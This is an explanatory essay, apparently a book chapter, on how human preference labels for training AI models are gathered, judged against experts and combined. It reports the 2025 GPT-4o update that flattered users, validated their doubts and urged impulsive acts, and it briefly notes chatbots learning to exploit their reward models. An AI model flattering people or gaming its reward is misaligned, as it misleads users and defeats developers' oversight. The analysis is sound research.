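| Two answers side by side | Which answer the user chose for their own request | A user in a hurry may click on either |
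| Public arena | Which of two unnamed models' answers visitors prefer | Visitors may be testing the models, with nothing at stake |
| A/B test | How groups with different versions vote and behave | People may use a chatbot more without being better off |
| The user's next message | Signs of satisfaction or annoyance | Many messages give no sign of either |

Somebody still has to interpret the user's next message. In *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), a study of programmers' conversations with an AI assistant, annotators looked for signs that the programmer was satisfied with the previous answer. They didn't try to judge whether the answer was correct, because the researchers considered this "extremely challenging" for anyone who didn't fully understand the task. If the annotators couldn't tell whether the programmer was satisfied after about three minutes, they marked it "Cannot Judge".

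Most users never rate an answer, and those who do may not be typical. Suppose 70% of users are satisfied with an answer, but only 1% of satisfied users click a rating button, compared with 3% of dissatisfied ones. Then only 44% of the clicks will be a thumbs up. Collecting more clicks wouldn't correct this bias. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, so if just one in a thousand had clicked once a week, they would have produced half a million labels a week, with the same bias.

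Style also affects votes. A long, friendly answer with neat headings can win the vote of someone who doesn't check what it says. In 2024, Chatbot Arena, the best-known public arena, began publishing rankings that adjust for length and formatting. In effect, its operators estimate the bonus that voters give to these features and subtract it. This also removes some credit for formatting that makes an answer more useful to some people.

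Attention varies too, and users are harder to check than raters. A company can hide test questions among a contractor's tasks, but it can't choose what users ask or make them repeat a comparison. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose a way round this. The developer shows each user one answer from a stronger model and one from a weaker model, then looks at how often they choose the stronger model's answer. An attentive user should choose it more often than somebody who clicks at random. If $\mu$ is the share of comparisons in which a careful person would choose the stronger model, a user with attentiveness $\eta$ chooses it with probability

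$$\frac12 + \eta\left(\mu-\frac12\right)$$

Attentiveness runs from 0 for random clicking to 1 for full care. Suppose careful people choose the stronger model 80% of the time and one user chooses it 65% of the time. Random clicking would choose it 50% of the time, so the user is 15 points above chance and careful people are 30 points above, which puts the user's estimated attentiveness at 0.5. An algorithm alternates between estimating how attentiveness varies across all users and how attentive each one probably is, until the estimates settle. The developer then drops the votes of the least attentive users.

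Cai and Li assumed 50 votes per user in most of their experiments, which is too few to estimate any one person's attentiveness precisely. For the user who chose the stronger model 65% of the time, attentiveness could be anywhere from about 0.06 to 0.94. Combining information across users helps, but some careful people will still have their votes discarded.

In simulations with 400 simulated users, a reward model chose for the attentive users, and the careless ones chose at random. Dropping the least attentive fifth improved training. With requests from one dataset, the trained model beat its starting version 67% of the time, up from 63% without filtering. In other settings, the gain ranged from one to six percentage points. Filtering had no effect when both answers came from the same model, because attentive and careless users then choose each side equally often.

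The method works poorly for people with unusual tastes. Someone who likes short answers might carefully choose the weaker model's answer half the time, and the formula would rate them as if they had clicked at random. Cai and Li suggest grouping users or taking their requests into account when this is a problem. The developer also needs to know $\mu$ in advance. A user who chooses the stronger model 60% of the time could be fully attentive if $\mu$ is 0.6, or barely attentive if $\mu$ is 1. Cai and Li would estimate $\mu$ by having engineers or language experts label a few dozen comparisons, so deciding how far to trust users still depends partly on other people's judgement of the answers.

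### The GPT-4o update

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Among other changes, the update gave users' approval more influence on training by adding a reward signal based on their thumbs up and thumbs down. The new version flattered people and, as OpenAI later admitted, also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

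Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as the single-minded pursuit of human approval. By this description, both hired raters and users can cause it, since a rater may also mark down an answer for contradicting someone.

OpenAI's checks before the release had mostly looked good, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like the new version. The company also had expert testers, experienced employees who knew the Model Spec well, spend time talking to the model. Some were concerned about the change in tone and style, and some said the model felt slightly off, though they didn't identify sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI released the new version anyway because of the positive signals from users, and afterwards called this the wrong decision.

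Over the weekend, OpenAI watched how people used the new version and what they said about it. By Sunday it was clear something was wrong. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

The company's explanation changed a little as it investigated. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* first attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. A few days later, OpenAI said that several changes, including ones to memory and to the freshness of the data, had each looked beneficial alone but had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It added that the thumbs data had probably made things worse because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

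Changing only the weights given to the two signals can change which answer scores higher. Suppose the main signal favours an honest answer over a flattering one by 0.5, while the thumbs signal favours the flattering one by 0.8. If the main signal has 90% of the weight, the honest answer leads by 0.37. If the weights are equal, the flattering answer leads by 0.15. The flattering answer leads whenever the thumbs signal has more than about 38% of the weight.

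OpenAI called its account an early assessment and didn't publish a comparison with a model trained without the thumbs data. The episode is good evidence that users' approval can push a model towards flattery, but it doesn't show how much of this failure came from that data.

OpenAI said it would let problems with a model's behaviour block a release even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to test for sycophancy before releases, give more weight to hands-on testing, and add an opt-in early trial for users. In training, it planned to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. Contractors on Project Lily now also rate real conversations for sycophancy.

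This is a strong argument against treating users' approval as always the better target. Someone who announces that they are quitting tomorrow may give a thumbs up to a reply that praises their courage. A rater, who hasn't received the compliment, may more easily notice that the reply doesn't mention how they will pay rent. But the episode doesn't show that hired raters are the safer choice. OpenAI's own experienced staff sensed a problem, and what users said and did after the release helped the company recognize it.

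### Approval now and approval later

A thumbs up records what a user thinks on first reading an answer. OpenAI planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction so that training would use more of what users think later, which is closer to informed approval.

People don't always judge better when they change their minds, though. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants judged the same pairs again in a second session. They preferred the same answer 73.9% of the time when they had first called it much better, and 58.6% of the time when they had called it slightly better. Some of those who chose differently may have reconsidered, while others may just have been inconsistent.

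A developer can tell a real change in preference from plain inconsistency by checking which way users switch. Suppose 100 users compare a flattering answer with a blunt one, and 60 choose the flattering one. A week later, 20 of those 60 switch to the blunt answer, while only five of the other 40 switch to the flattering one. Plain inconsistency should produce about as many switches in each direction, and a split at least as uneven as 20 to 5 would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. As a group, these users have turned against flattery. Because 55 of the 100 now choose the blunt answer, a developer that trained on their first choices would favor the answer most of them later rejected.

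The best time to ask users again depends on the request. The tenant can judge the letter properly only after finding out whether the deadline was right, but someone who took a sensible risk on a new career and was unlucky may blame good advice for the result. For the career question, asking after a few days would give the user time to reflect before luck has much influence. Fewer people will answer the second time, so the developer should also compare the first choices of those who reply with the first choices of those who don't.

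## Comparing raters with experts

Users know what they wanted, but both they and the raters may not know whether an answer is right. If a tenant's letter in one answer gives the wrong deadline, a housing lawyer would see the error and pick the other answer.

Experts also disagree with raters when nobody has missed anything, because some choices are a matter of preference. For *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* (2026), 73 annotators chose between pairs of Python programs that solved the same problem but differed in style, for example in how many comments they contained.

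A missed error is a good reason to overrule a rater, because the rater would probably have chosen differently if they had known about it. If the rater and the expert simply have different standards, there is good reason to overrule the rater only when the principal wants the expert's standards applied, as a publisher might with a tool for editing novels.

When a rater disagrees with an expert, the rater may have missed something or may have different priorities. A developer can often find out which by telling the rater what the expert noticed and asking again. A rater who switches had missed something. A rater who keeps their choice because the tenant needs a letter and can easily correct one number has different priorities from the lawyer. Some raters will switch just because an expert objected, so the developer should include a few false objections that sound expert and see who accepts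 those too.

### Faults in answers that raters had called flawless

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to point out problems in other models' answers. They ran it on a large part of ChatGPT's training data that a first rater had called "flawless", most of which wasn't code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer with the critique in view. In 24% of these cases, the contractor agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without a critique, the rating was similarly poor only 6% of the time.

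The 24% is a share of the "flawless" answers that CriticGPT had flagged, not of all "flawless" answers. If CriticGPT had flagged half of them, the confirmed faults would come to 12% of the total. CriticGPT raised the figure from 6% to 24% both by picking out suspicious answers and by explaining what was wrong with them. It also sometimes invented bugs, and some contractors may have believed it.

Even so, the result casts doubt on using a second rater to catch the first one's mistakes, since both may lack the same knowledge.

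Professional experience didn't solve the problem either. In the code part of the study, the contractors reported a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the programs, and spent about 50 minutes on each review. They still caught far fewer deliberately inserted bugs than CriticGPT did, and fewer than ordinary ChatGPT. McAleese and colleagues attribute this mainly to contractors making fewer comments, then to gaps in their knowledge of particular software libraries, then to the difficulty of the bugs. Contractors who worked with CriticGPT wrote more thorough reviews than contractors working alone, and reported fewer imaginary bugs than CriticGPT did alone.

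One of the paper's examples shows how a competent reader can miss an error. A user wants a function that opens files only inside a folder called "/safedir". ChatGPT's program checks whether the file's path starts with "/safedir". That looks sensible and works in ordinary use, but a folder called "/safedir2" would also pass, so an attacker could get around the check.

Running the code does help raters catch errors that show up on the screen. In *BigCodeArena* (2025), users voted on pairs of AI-written programs after trying them out. Two programmers with more than five years' experience then ran the code and judged 470 of the same conversations without seeing the votes. They agreed with the original voters 80.4% and 86.0% of the time, and with each other 83.2% of the time. So on average, the experts agreed with the voters as often as they agreed with each other. But the faulty folder check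 would probably have gone unnoticed in this test, because a user trying out the program has no reason to create "/safedir2".

### Medical and legal answers

Raters usually can't check a medical answer by running it, as they can with code. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had four physicians grade GPT-3's answers to questions from a telemedicine site for accuracy. They then showed 96 members of the public these answers mixed with doctors' answers, without saying who wrote each one. Participants judged 95% of the high-accuracy AI answers to be valid, 87% of the low-accuracy ones and 81% of the doctors' answers.

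These lay judges favoured the more accurate AI answers, but only slightly. Suppose a rater compares a high-accuracy answer with a low-accuracy one, chooses whichever seems valid, and flips a coin if both or neither seem valid. On these figures, the rater would choose the more accurate answer about 54% of the time.

GPT-3 is now very old, and the physicians who graded its answers apparently knew that AI had written them. In a follow-up, physicians who knew the source rated AI answers as much less accurate than doctors' answers, while a separate group who didn't know found no significant difference. Some of the "low-accuracy" answers may therefore have deserved a higher grade.

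Lawyers seem to have a similar bias. In *It Cannot Be Right If It Was Written by AI* (2024), 75 lawyers and law students clearly preferred documents that they believed a person had written. A developer should therefore hide the source from its experts, although this may not be enough. After a blind comparison of several companies' models, OpenAI warned that its experts might still have recognized the models by their style. OpenAI's own models often used em dashes, and Grok occasionally mentioned its own name.

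The results of *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) are consistent with those of Shekar and colleagues. Five physicians and ten lay people rated several chatbots' answers to patients' questions. The physicians saw clear differences between the models, but the lay people liked them all about equally. Lay people tended to find ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when physicians considered them more accurate and complete. A rater who rewards clarity could therefore unknowingly favor less accurate answers. Because the study had only ten lay raters, half of them undergraduates, it is little more than a reason to check for the pattern elsewhere.

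But lay judges can sometimes detect a weak answer. In *Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages From Patients*, a panel of patients judged replies to messages from people with cancer. For general education about the illness, the panel trusted the chatbot and the physicians about equally. For medical decisions, it rated 49% of the chatbot's replies as slightly trustworthy or worse, compared with 7% of the physicians'. Perhaps a reply that avoids the decision is easier to notice than one that gets a fact wrong.

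Judges can also agree on which answer is better without agreeing on the errors in it. *Human vs. artificial intelligence* compared physicians' and ChatGPT's answers to 70 questions about medicines, using judges at three levels of expertise.

| Evaluator | Preferred the physician's answer | Found an error in the physician's answer | Found an error in ChatGPT's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 69 of 70 | 4 of 70 | 32 of 70 |
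| Advanced | 68 of 70 | 5 of 70 | 23 of 70 |
| Expert | 70 of 70 | 12 of 70 | 39 of 70 |

Here a developer could have hired the beginner and got nearly the same preference labels, because one answer was usually much better than the other. When both answers come from the same good model, the choice may depend on a single error, and the expert reported three times as many errors in the physicians' answers as the beginner did. But evaluators with more training don't always report more errors. The advanced evaluator reported fewer in ChatGPT's answers than the beginner did.

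In law, much of the evidence concerns what lay people prefer, not what they miss. *Objection Overruled! Lay People can Distinguish Large Language Models from Lawyers* (2024) describes three experiments with 288 lay people in all, two of which examined whether people would act on legal advice. They were more willing to act on a language model's advice than on a lawyer's when they didn't know the source, but not when they did. This matters for preference training because raters usually don't know the source. But the result doesn't show that the lay people chose worse advice, because the model's advice may have been just as sound.

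### Gemini's raters and the skip button

The simplest protection against missed errors is to let raters pass questions to someone who knows the subject. In December 2024, TechCrunch reported that Google had restricted this for contractors who evaluated its Gemini models through the outsourcing firm GlobalLogic. Under the earlier guidelines, raters were to skip a task if they lacked critical expertise, for instance in coding or mathematics, according to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*. The new version read, "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge." Raters were to rate the parts they understood and note that they didn't know the field. They could still skip prompts that were missing much of the information or contained harmful content that required special consent. One contractor objected that skipping was meant to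 give the task to someone better.

Google replied that the ratings don't directly affect its models, which it later repeated to the Guardian. It added that raters also give useful feedback on style and format. A spokesperson said the change wouldn't necessarily make Gemini less accurate, because raters were judging only the parts they understood.

That is a reasonable defence if Google records those parts separately. Someone with no medical training can tell that a table is unreadable. But if the form also asks for an overall rating, the rater's opinion of the table is treated as an opinion of the whole answer, including the dose in the third row. The note helps only if someone reads it and either excludes the rating or sends the answer to a specialist.

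Some raters later said they were asked to judge more than layout. A Guardian investigation, which the sociologist Antonio Casilli reposted in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (2025), quotes a rater who said he got several questions a day that he wasn't qualified to handle. He said he had recently had to check the accuracy of answers about astrophysics and mathematics, though he had "no knowledge" of either. If his account is right, at least some raters were judging facts outside their field.

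### When trained judges want something else

Fiction is the clearest case of raters and experts applying different standards, because it rarely contains factual errors that either group could miss. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, asked trained writers and three AI models to write passages of up to 450 words in the style of well-known authors. The judges were 28 writers from master's programmes in creative writing and 516 college-educated general readers. They saw one human and one AI passage at a time, without being told which was which, and made 10,920 judgements.

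When the models worked from a prompt alone, the odds ratio for writing quality was 0.13 among trained readers and 1.82 among general readers. This ratio is the AI passage's odds of winning divided by the human passage's odds, so a value below 1 favours the human. Reading it as ordinary odds exaggerates the difference. These ratios mean that trained readers picked the AI passage about 27% of the time and general readers about 57%, so a developer who used each group's majority choice would get opposite labels.

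The gap narrowed after the researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT on each author's complete works. Trained readers then chose its passages 58% of the time and general readers 70%. Before fine-tuning, trained readers had tended to reject passages that an AI detector could easily identify, partly because of their clichés, while general readers hardly minded.

*The Reader is the Metric* (2025) helps explain why studies of AI fiction contradict each other. It groups readers by the features of a text that predict their ratings, and finds that one group, mostly lay readers, favours varied vocabulary, complex sentences and readability. In earlier studies, average readers tended to prefer the AI's writing, while the literary experts in one study preferred the humans'. These studies also compared the AI with different human writers, from average to professional, so differences between readers may not fully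 explain the conflicting results.

I would not want a developer to overrule general readers simply because trained writers find their taste poor, but there is an argument for giving the writers' judgments some weight. A rater who sees a cliché once may enjoy it, but someone who uses a chatbot every day will see it hundreds of times. Trained writers have already read a great deal, so their judgments may predict what regular users will think in six months. A developer can test this by having regular users judge the same kind of passage again after a few months of use.

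Professionals within one field can differ as much as experts and lay people do. *Complementary Human-AI Clinical Reasoning in Ophthalmology* (2025) compared written answers by AMIE, a medical AI system, with those of the doctors who had supplied the cases. Eye doctors judged the answers without knowing who had written them. Consultants, the most senior group, chose AMIE's answer 36% of the time, fellows 55% and residents 67%. The consultants may have spotted errors that the residents missed, or wanted a different kind of answer. A developer that hires ophthalmologists without asking about seniority could get ratings that favor either the AI or the doctors.

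Patients, clinicians and outside judges often agree about empathy. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, a review that pooled earlier studies, found that all three groups rated AI replies higher than physicians' replies, by about one standard deviation overall. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen AI reply would score higher than a randomly chosen physician's reply about 76% of the time. But *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, another review, notes that replies rated higher for empathy sometimes agreed less with the scientific consensus and had more potential for harm, so someone still needs to check the advice in a kind reply.

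### How often experts agree with each other

Experts, like developers, disagree with each other, which limits how often a rater can match them. The table gives some recent figures, with chance-corrected agreement where available or easy to estimate.

| Experts | What they judged | Agreement | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians, HealthBench | Whether a health answer meets a written criterion | about 78% | about 0.37 |
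| Professionals, GDPval | Which piece of work is better | 71% | – |
| Programmers, BigCodeArena | Which program is better, after running both | 83% | 0.67 |
| Trained writers, Chakrabarty and colleagues | Which passage is better written, before fine-tuning | – | 0.41 |
| Communication experts, Kumar and colleagues | 21 aspects of supportive replies | – | 0.11 to 0.84, median 0.58 |

Experts disagree even when they spend a long time grading. For OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025), a test based on real tasks from 44 occupations, experienced professionals took an average of 109 minutes to grade a task for the first time. They agreed only 71% of the time, counting a tie against a win as half a match. Ignoring ties, a rater who always sided with the majority would match any one of these experts only 71% to 82% of the time. Agreement was highest for the weakest models, whose work is easiest to tell from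 a professional's, so it may well fall as models improve.

The HealthBench figure comes from *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026), which analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians. The physicians split on 22.5% of cases. They marked 77% of all criteria as met, and two physicians marking at random at that rate would already agree about 65% of the time, which is why the figure corrected for chance is so low. Differences in strictness between physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in their labels, so replacing the strictest ones would achieve little.

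When a question left out information or used ambiguous wording, the odds of physicians disagreeing were 2.55 times as high as for questions with no uncertainty. Genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Missing information and ambiguous wording explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, but a developer can reduce that part by giving the physicians more information about the patient.

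Experts also agree more about features they can point to in the text. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, had three experts, a group of crowd workers and several language models judge 200 conversations about personal troubles. The experts' chance-corrected agreement was 0.77 on whether a reply gave practical advice, but 0.29 on whether it communicated an understanding of the other person's feelings. The language models agreed with the experts most on the aspects where the experts agreed with each other. The crowd workers' agreement with the experts hardly followed this pattern, which suggests that the difficulty of the question was not the only reason their judgments differed from the experts'.

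*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) describes something similar in the classification of texts for research. Expert coders agreed with each other less on less reliable tasks, but on both kinds of task crowd workers agreed with the experts less often than the experts agreed with each other. A developer has good reason to look for errors when raters differ from experts who mostly agree, but it has no expert answer to impose when the experts are split.

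### Twelve judges and one wrong deadline

Suppose ten lay raters and two housing lawyers compare the two answers to the tenant. Answer A is the fluent letter with the wrong deadline, and B gives the right deadline but no letter. Eight of the lay raters choose A. The other two choose B because it suggests a tenants' advice service, and they haven't noticed that A's deadline is wrong either. Both lawyers look up the law and choose B.

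The developer then tells the lay raters that the deadline in A is wrong and asks them again. Five of the eight switch to B. The other three stay with A, because they think a tenant would rather correct one number than write a whole letter.

| Who decides | Votes for A | Votes for B | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ten lay raters | 8 | 2 | A |
| All twelve, with one vote each | 8 | 4 | A |
| The two lawyers | 0 | 2 | B |
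| The ten lay raters, once they know the deadline | 3 | 7 | B |

If the developer trains on the lay raters' first votes, the reward model learns a gap of 1.39 in favour of A. Adding the lawyers' votes halves the gap to 0.69, still in favour of A. With the informed votes, the gap is 0.85 in favour of B.

The lawyers' votes and the informed votes produce the same label here, but they wouldn't always. If the error had been a misspelt street name, the lawyers might still have rejected the letter as unprofessional, while most lay raters, told about the mistake, might have kept it. The developer would then have to decide whether it wanted a lawyer's idea of a good letter or a tenant's. For the deadline, the lawyers need to answer only one factual question, which takes them much less time than judging both answers.

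## Combining labels when raters disagree

Three of the ten lay raters still preferred the tenant's letter after hearing that its deadline was wrong, so their disagreement wasn't an oversight. But a reward model gives each answer one score, so their preference only slightly narrows the gap between the two letters' scores. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) describe such a model as learning the tastes of a "mythical user", an imaginary person whose choices best explain everyone's combined choices. This user's tastes may not match those of any actual rater.

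### What raters disagree about

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, looked for comparisons on which raters disagreed and weren't just lukewarm. In MultiPref, four raters judged each of about 10,000 pairs of answers and marked each preference as slight or significant. The researchers kept the pairs on which raters chose different answers and at least one had a significant preference, which left about 39% of the pairs. In HelpSteer2, three to five raters scored each answer separately from 1 to 5, so the researchers treated a difference of one point as a slight preference and a larger one as significant. Of about 12,000 pairs in that dataset, 24% qualified.

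They then read samples of these pairs to find out why raters had disagreed. A pair could have several causes.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
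| Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| Whether to comply or refuse | 5% | 4% |
| What the model is able to do | 4% | 4% |

The researchers had to use judgement to sort the causes, and their chance-corrected agreement with each other was just under 0.6. They may also have undercounted errors, since they could count only the ones they noticed. Still, most of these disagreements look like differences in what people want.

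Reward models scored the two answers in a pair almost as far apart when raters disagreed as when they agreed. One model, trained on HelpSteer2's combined scores, put the answers 1.57 points apart on average when raters agreed on a winner, and 1.34 apart when some raters significantly preferred one answer and some the other. When most raters called the pair a tie, the gap was 0.86. A chatbot trained on these rewards would learn to favour one side of a dispute almost as firmly as it favours an answer that everybody likes. An AI judge with a standard prompt did no better, naming a winner in 74% of MultiPref's disputed pairs and 73% of the agreed ones.

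### Strong minorities and circular majorities

Suppose 60 raters slightly prefer answer A, which is worth one unit more to each of them than answer B. The other 40 strongly prefer B, which is worth five units more to each. If everyone picks their favourite, A wins by 60 to 40 and the reward model learns a gap of 0.41 in its favour. But if A is chosen over B, the first group gains 60 units in total and the second loses 200. This comparison assumes that a unit means the same to everybody, which is hard to check, but the difference is so large that the units only need to be roughly comparable.

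Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) give a more realistic case in *Distributional Preference Learning*. A company uses its customers' choices to train a chatbot that helps American students apply to college. Most customers are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. This saves most students a few seconds, but some low-income students may never find out how they could afford college.

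Less decisive raters could produce a better result in the 60–40 case. If each person's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, with their own benefits in place of the rewards, somebody who prefers A by one unit picks it only 73% of the time, while somebody who prefers B by five units picks B more than 99% of the time. A's share of the votes falls to 44% and B wins, because the first group's hesitation reflects how little they care. If everyone's choices were twice as sensitive to the benefits, A would win again with 53%.

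Majority preferences can also form a cycle even when no individual's do. If three raters rank three answers ABC, BCA and CAB, two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) uses this old voting paradox to show that no reward model can represent some group preferences. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to these votes would score all three answers equally and predict an even split on every pair, although each vote went two to one.

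### Hidden context and the Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term hidden context for anything that affects a rater's choice but that the reward model never sees. The rater's identity is one example, and so is the instruction the rater was following. They proved that standard preference learning combines choices across hidden contexts in the same way as the Borda count, a voting rule. An answer's Borda count is the average share of people who prefer it to each of the other answers. With $m$ answers, it is

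$$B(a) = \frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{b \neq a} P(a \succ b)$$

With unlimited data, and pairs drawn evenly from all the answers, the reward model ranks the answers in order of their Borda counts.

Suppose the chatbot can give gentle, blunt or vague career advice. Of 100 people, 60 rank gentle first, blunt second and vague last, and the other 40 rank blunt first, vague second and gentle last.

| Answer | Preferred to gentle | Preferred to blunt | Preferred to vague | Borda count |
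|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Blunt | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Vague | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

A majority prefers the gentle answer to either alternative, but the reward model ranks the blunt one first. That may be a fair compromise, since nobody puts the blunt answer last. It is harder to defend the result's dependence on the vague answer, which hardly anyone wants. Without the vague answer, the gentle one would win by 60 to 40. The ranking of two good answers can therefore depend on which bad answers the developer happened to include.

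The Borda count also rewards tactical voting. If the 60 people who like gentle advice pretended to prefer vague advice to blunt advice, the blunt answer's count would drop from 70% to 40%, and the gentle answer would win. A contractor has little reason to vote this way, but members of the public with a stake in a political question might if they understood how the developer used their votes.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also showed that the learned order does match average benefit if, roughly, people's opinions vary in the same way for every answer. The Pell Grant example doesn't meet this condition, because information about the grant matters enormously to some students and hardly at all to others. If each person simply picks the answer they prefer, no method can always recover the order of average benefits from comparisons alone.

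Gölz and colleagues calculated how much benefit this can cost when people's choices are noisy. They scale each user's benefit from 0 to 1 and let $\beta$ measure how closely choices follow it. Distortion is the best achievable average benefit divided by the average benefit that the trained model delivers, in the worst case. If each user makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion lower than

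$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{e^{\beta}+1}{e^{\beta}-1}$$

When $\beta$ is 1, this is 1.08, a small loss. When $\beta$ is 5, it is 2.53, so even the best method might deliver only 39% of the possible benefit. When $\beta$ is large, standard RLHF can do about twice as badly as the best method, and much worse once the developer limits how far the chatbot may drift from its starting model.

Nash learning from human feedback reaches the limit. It drops the single score and looks for a mixture of answers that no other mixture would beat in a vote. For the three raters whose preferences form a circle, that means giving each answer a third of the time. It wouldn't help the 40 people with strong preferences if everyone voted for their favourite, because A would still beat B.

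### Majority votes and vote shares

Many datasets keep only the majority's choice on each pair. This helps when raters disagree only because they sometimes make mistakes, as it did when OpenAI combined three labels on the same summaries. But when people's preferences really differ, it exaggerates the majority's lead. For example, if 60% of people prefer gentle advice, single labels produce a reward gap of 0.41. The majority of three labels raises the gap to 0.61, and the majority of five raises it to 0.77.

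*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest comparison of methods. The researchers asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate chatbot answers to requests involving gender. About three people rated each answer on a five-point scale. The researchers then combined the toxicity ratings in five ways, trained seven models on each version, and had GPT-4o-mini score the models' answers.

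| Method | What ratings of 1, 1 and 5 become | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 1, 1 and 5 | −0.242 |
| Average, rounded | 2 | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | 1 | −0.158 |
| First rater only | 1 | −0.146 |
| Full agreement only | Nothing, the answer is dropped | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority voting did. It also produced about three times as many training examples, but averaging the ratings into one per answer worked nearly as well, so the extra data probably explains little of the gap. More likely, both methods did better because they still counted the one rater who saw a problem. Requiring full agreement did badly at least partly because raters disagreed on 85% of the answers, which left little to train on. The lower toxicity shows that the outvoted ratings contained useful information, though it doesn't prove that the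 models served minorities better.

For comparisons between two answers, the equivalent is to train on the share of raters who chose each one. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) got mixed results from this in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*. On the RewardBench test, a reward model trained on MultiPref's vote shares was right 71.7% of the time, while one trained on majority labels was right 75.9% of the time. With HelpSteer3, vote shares did better, with 79.4% against 77.7%. They also trained a chatbot on each reward model and scored the chatbots with a stronger reward model. The chatbot trained with majority labels soon got worse as it learned to exploit its reward model.

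The main cost of using vote shares is paying for extra labels. Adding two raters to each of 10,000 pairs would cost at least $20,000 at Lambert's estimate of a dollar or more per label. A developer can limit the expense by collecting extra labels only on a random sample of pairs and on topics where it expects people to disagree.

### Predicting a spread of opinion

A small reward gap is ambiguous even with perfect vote shares. It can mean that nobody cares which answer wins, or that half the raters love one and half love the other. Distributional reward models try to separate these cases by predicting a range of scores for each answer. A common version predicts a mean $m$ and a spread $s$, and assumes that scores follow a bell curve:

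$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\left(\frac{m_A - m_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2 + s_B^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether such models could recognize a dispute. Given one pair that divided raters and one that didn't, an ordinary reward model trained on MultiPref picked out the disputed pair 46% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. Training it on every individual label didn't help. A version that predicted a mean and a spread reached 62% and was just as good at predicting which answer raters preferred. On HelpSteer2, a model that predicted the share of raters giving each score from 1 to 5 reached 65%, but it predicted preferences less accurately than the ordinary model (65.9% compared with 68.3%). The last two models need several labels per pair for training, but they can then flag disputes among new pairs that nobody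 has labeled. They are accurate enough to suggest where to send extra raters, but not to determine which pairs are disputed.

Fang and colleagues point out that comparisons alone can't determine the size of the spread, because doubling all the means and spreads leaves every predicted choice the same. They therefore also ask whether each answer is above a low bar and whether it is above a high one. Suppose the bars are at 0 and 1. If 84% of judgements put an answer above the first and 50% put it above the second, the only bell curve that fits has a mean of 1 and a spread of 1.

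With these extra labels, models trained on MultiPref rose to between 78% and 82% accuracy on RewardBench. But the labels came from another reward model or from AI judges, so some of the gain may come from imitating a stronger model. On a second test, PPE-P, one of these models scored 58.2%, slightly below the 59.3% achieved with plain vote shares.

A bell curve may also be the wrong shape for the ratings. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) found that repeated ratings of the same answer often form clusters or gather at opposite poles. If half of the raters give an answer 1 and half give it 5, a bell curve centred on 3 is highest at a score that nobody gave. The paper's model can learn a curve with several peaks, and it did so more often where people disagreed more.

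Once a developer can predict the spread, it can avoid answers that some people would find very bad. Siththaranjan and colleagues tried this on Anthropic's data, in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. On jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful answers, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher 25% of the time. Using a distributional model and scoring each answer near the bottom of its predicted range reduced that to 13%, but also lowered accuracy on helpfulness from 68% to 66%. That is a good trade for safety, but the same caution applied to poems would steer the chatbot away from anything that some readers love and others hate.

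### Weights, ensembles and separate models

In the Pell Grant example, suppose 80% of the customers are well off and vote against the information, while the other 20% vote for it. To change the result, the developer would have to give each low-income student's vote more than four times the weight of a better-off customer's. Weighting the sample to match all applicants wouldn't be enough if most applicants are well off too. The votes don't show how much each group stands to lose, so the developer can't work out the right weight from them. Asking people how strongly they feel would help, though some people give high ratings more readily than others.

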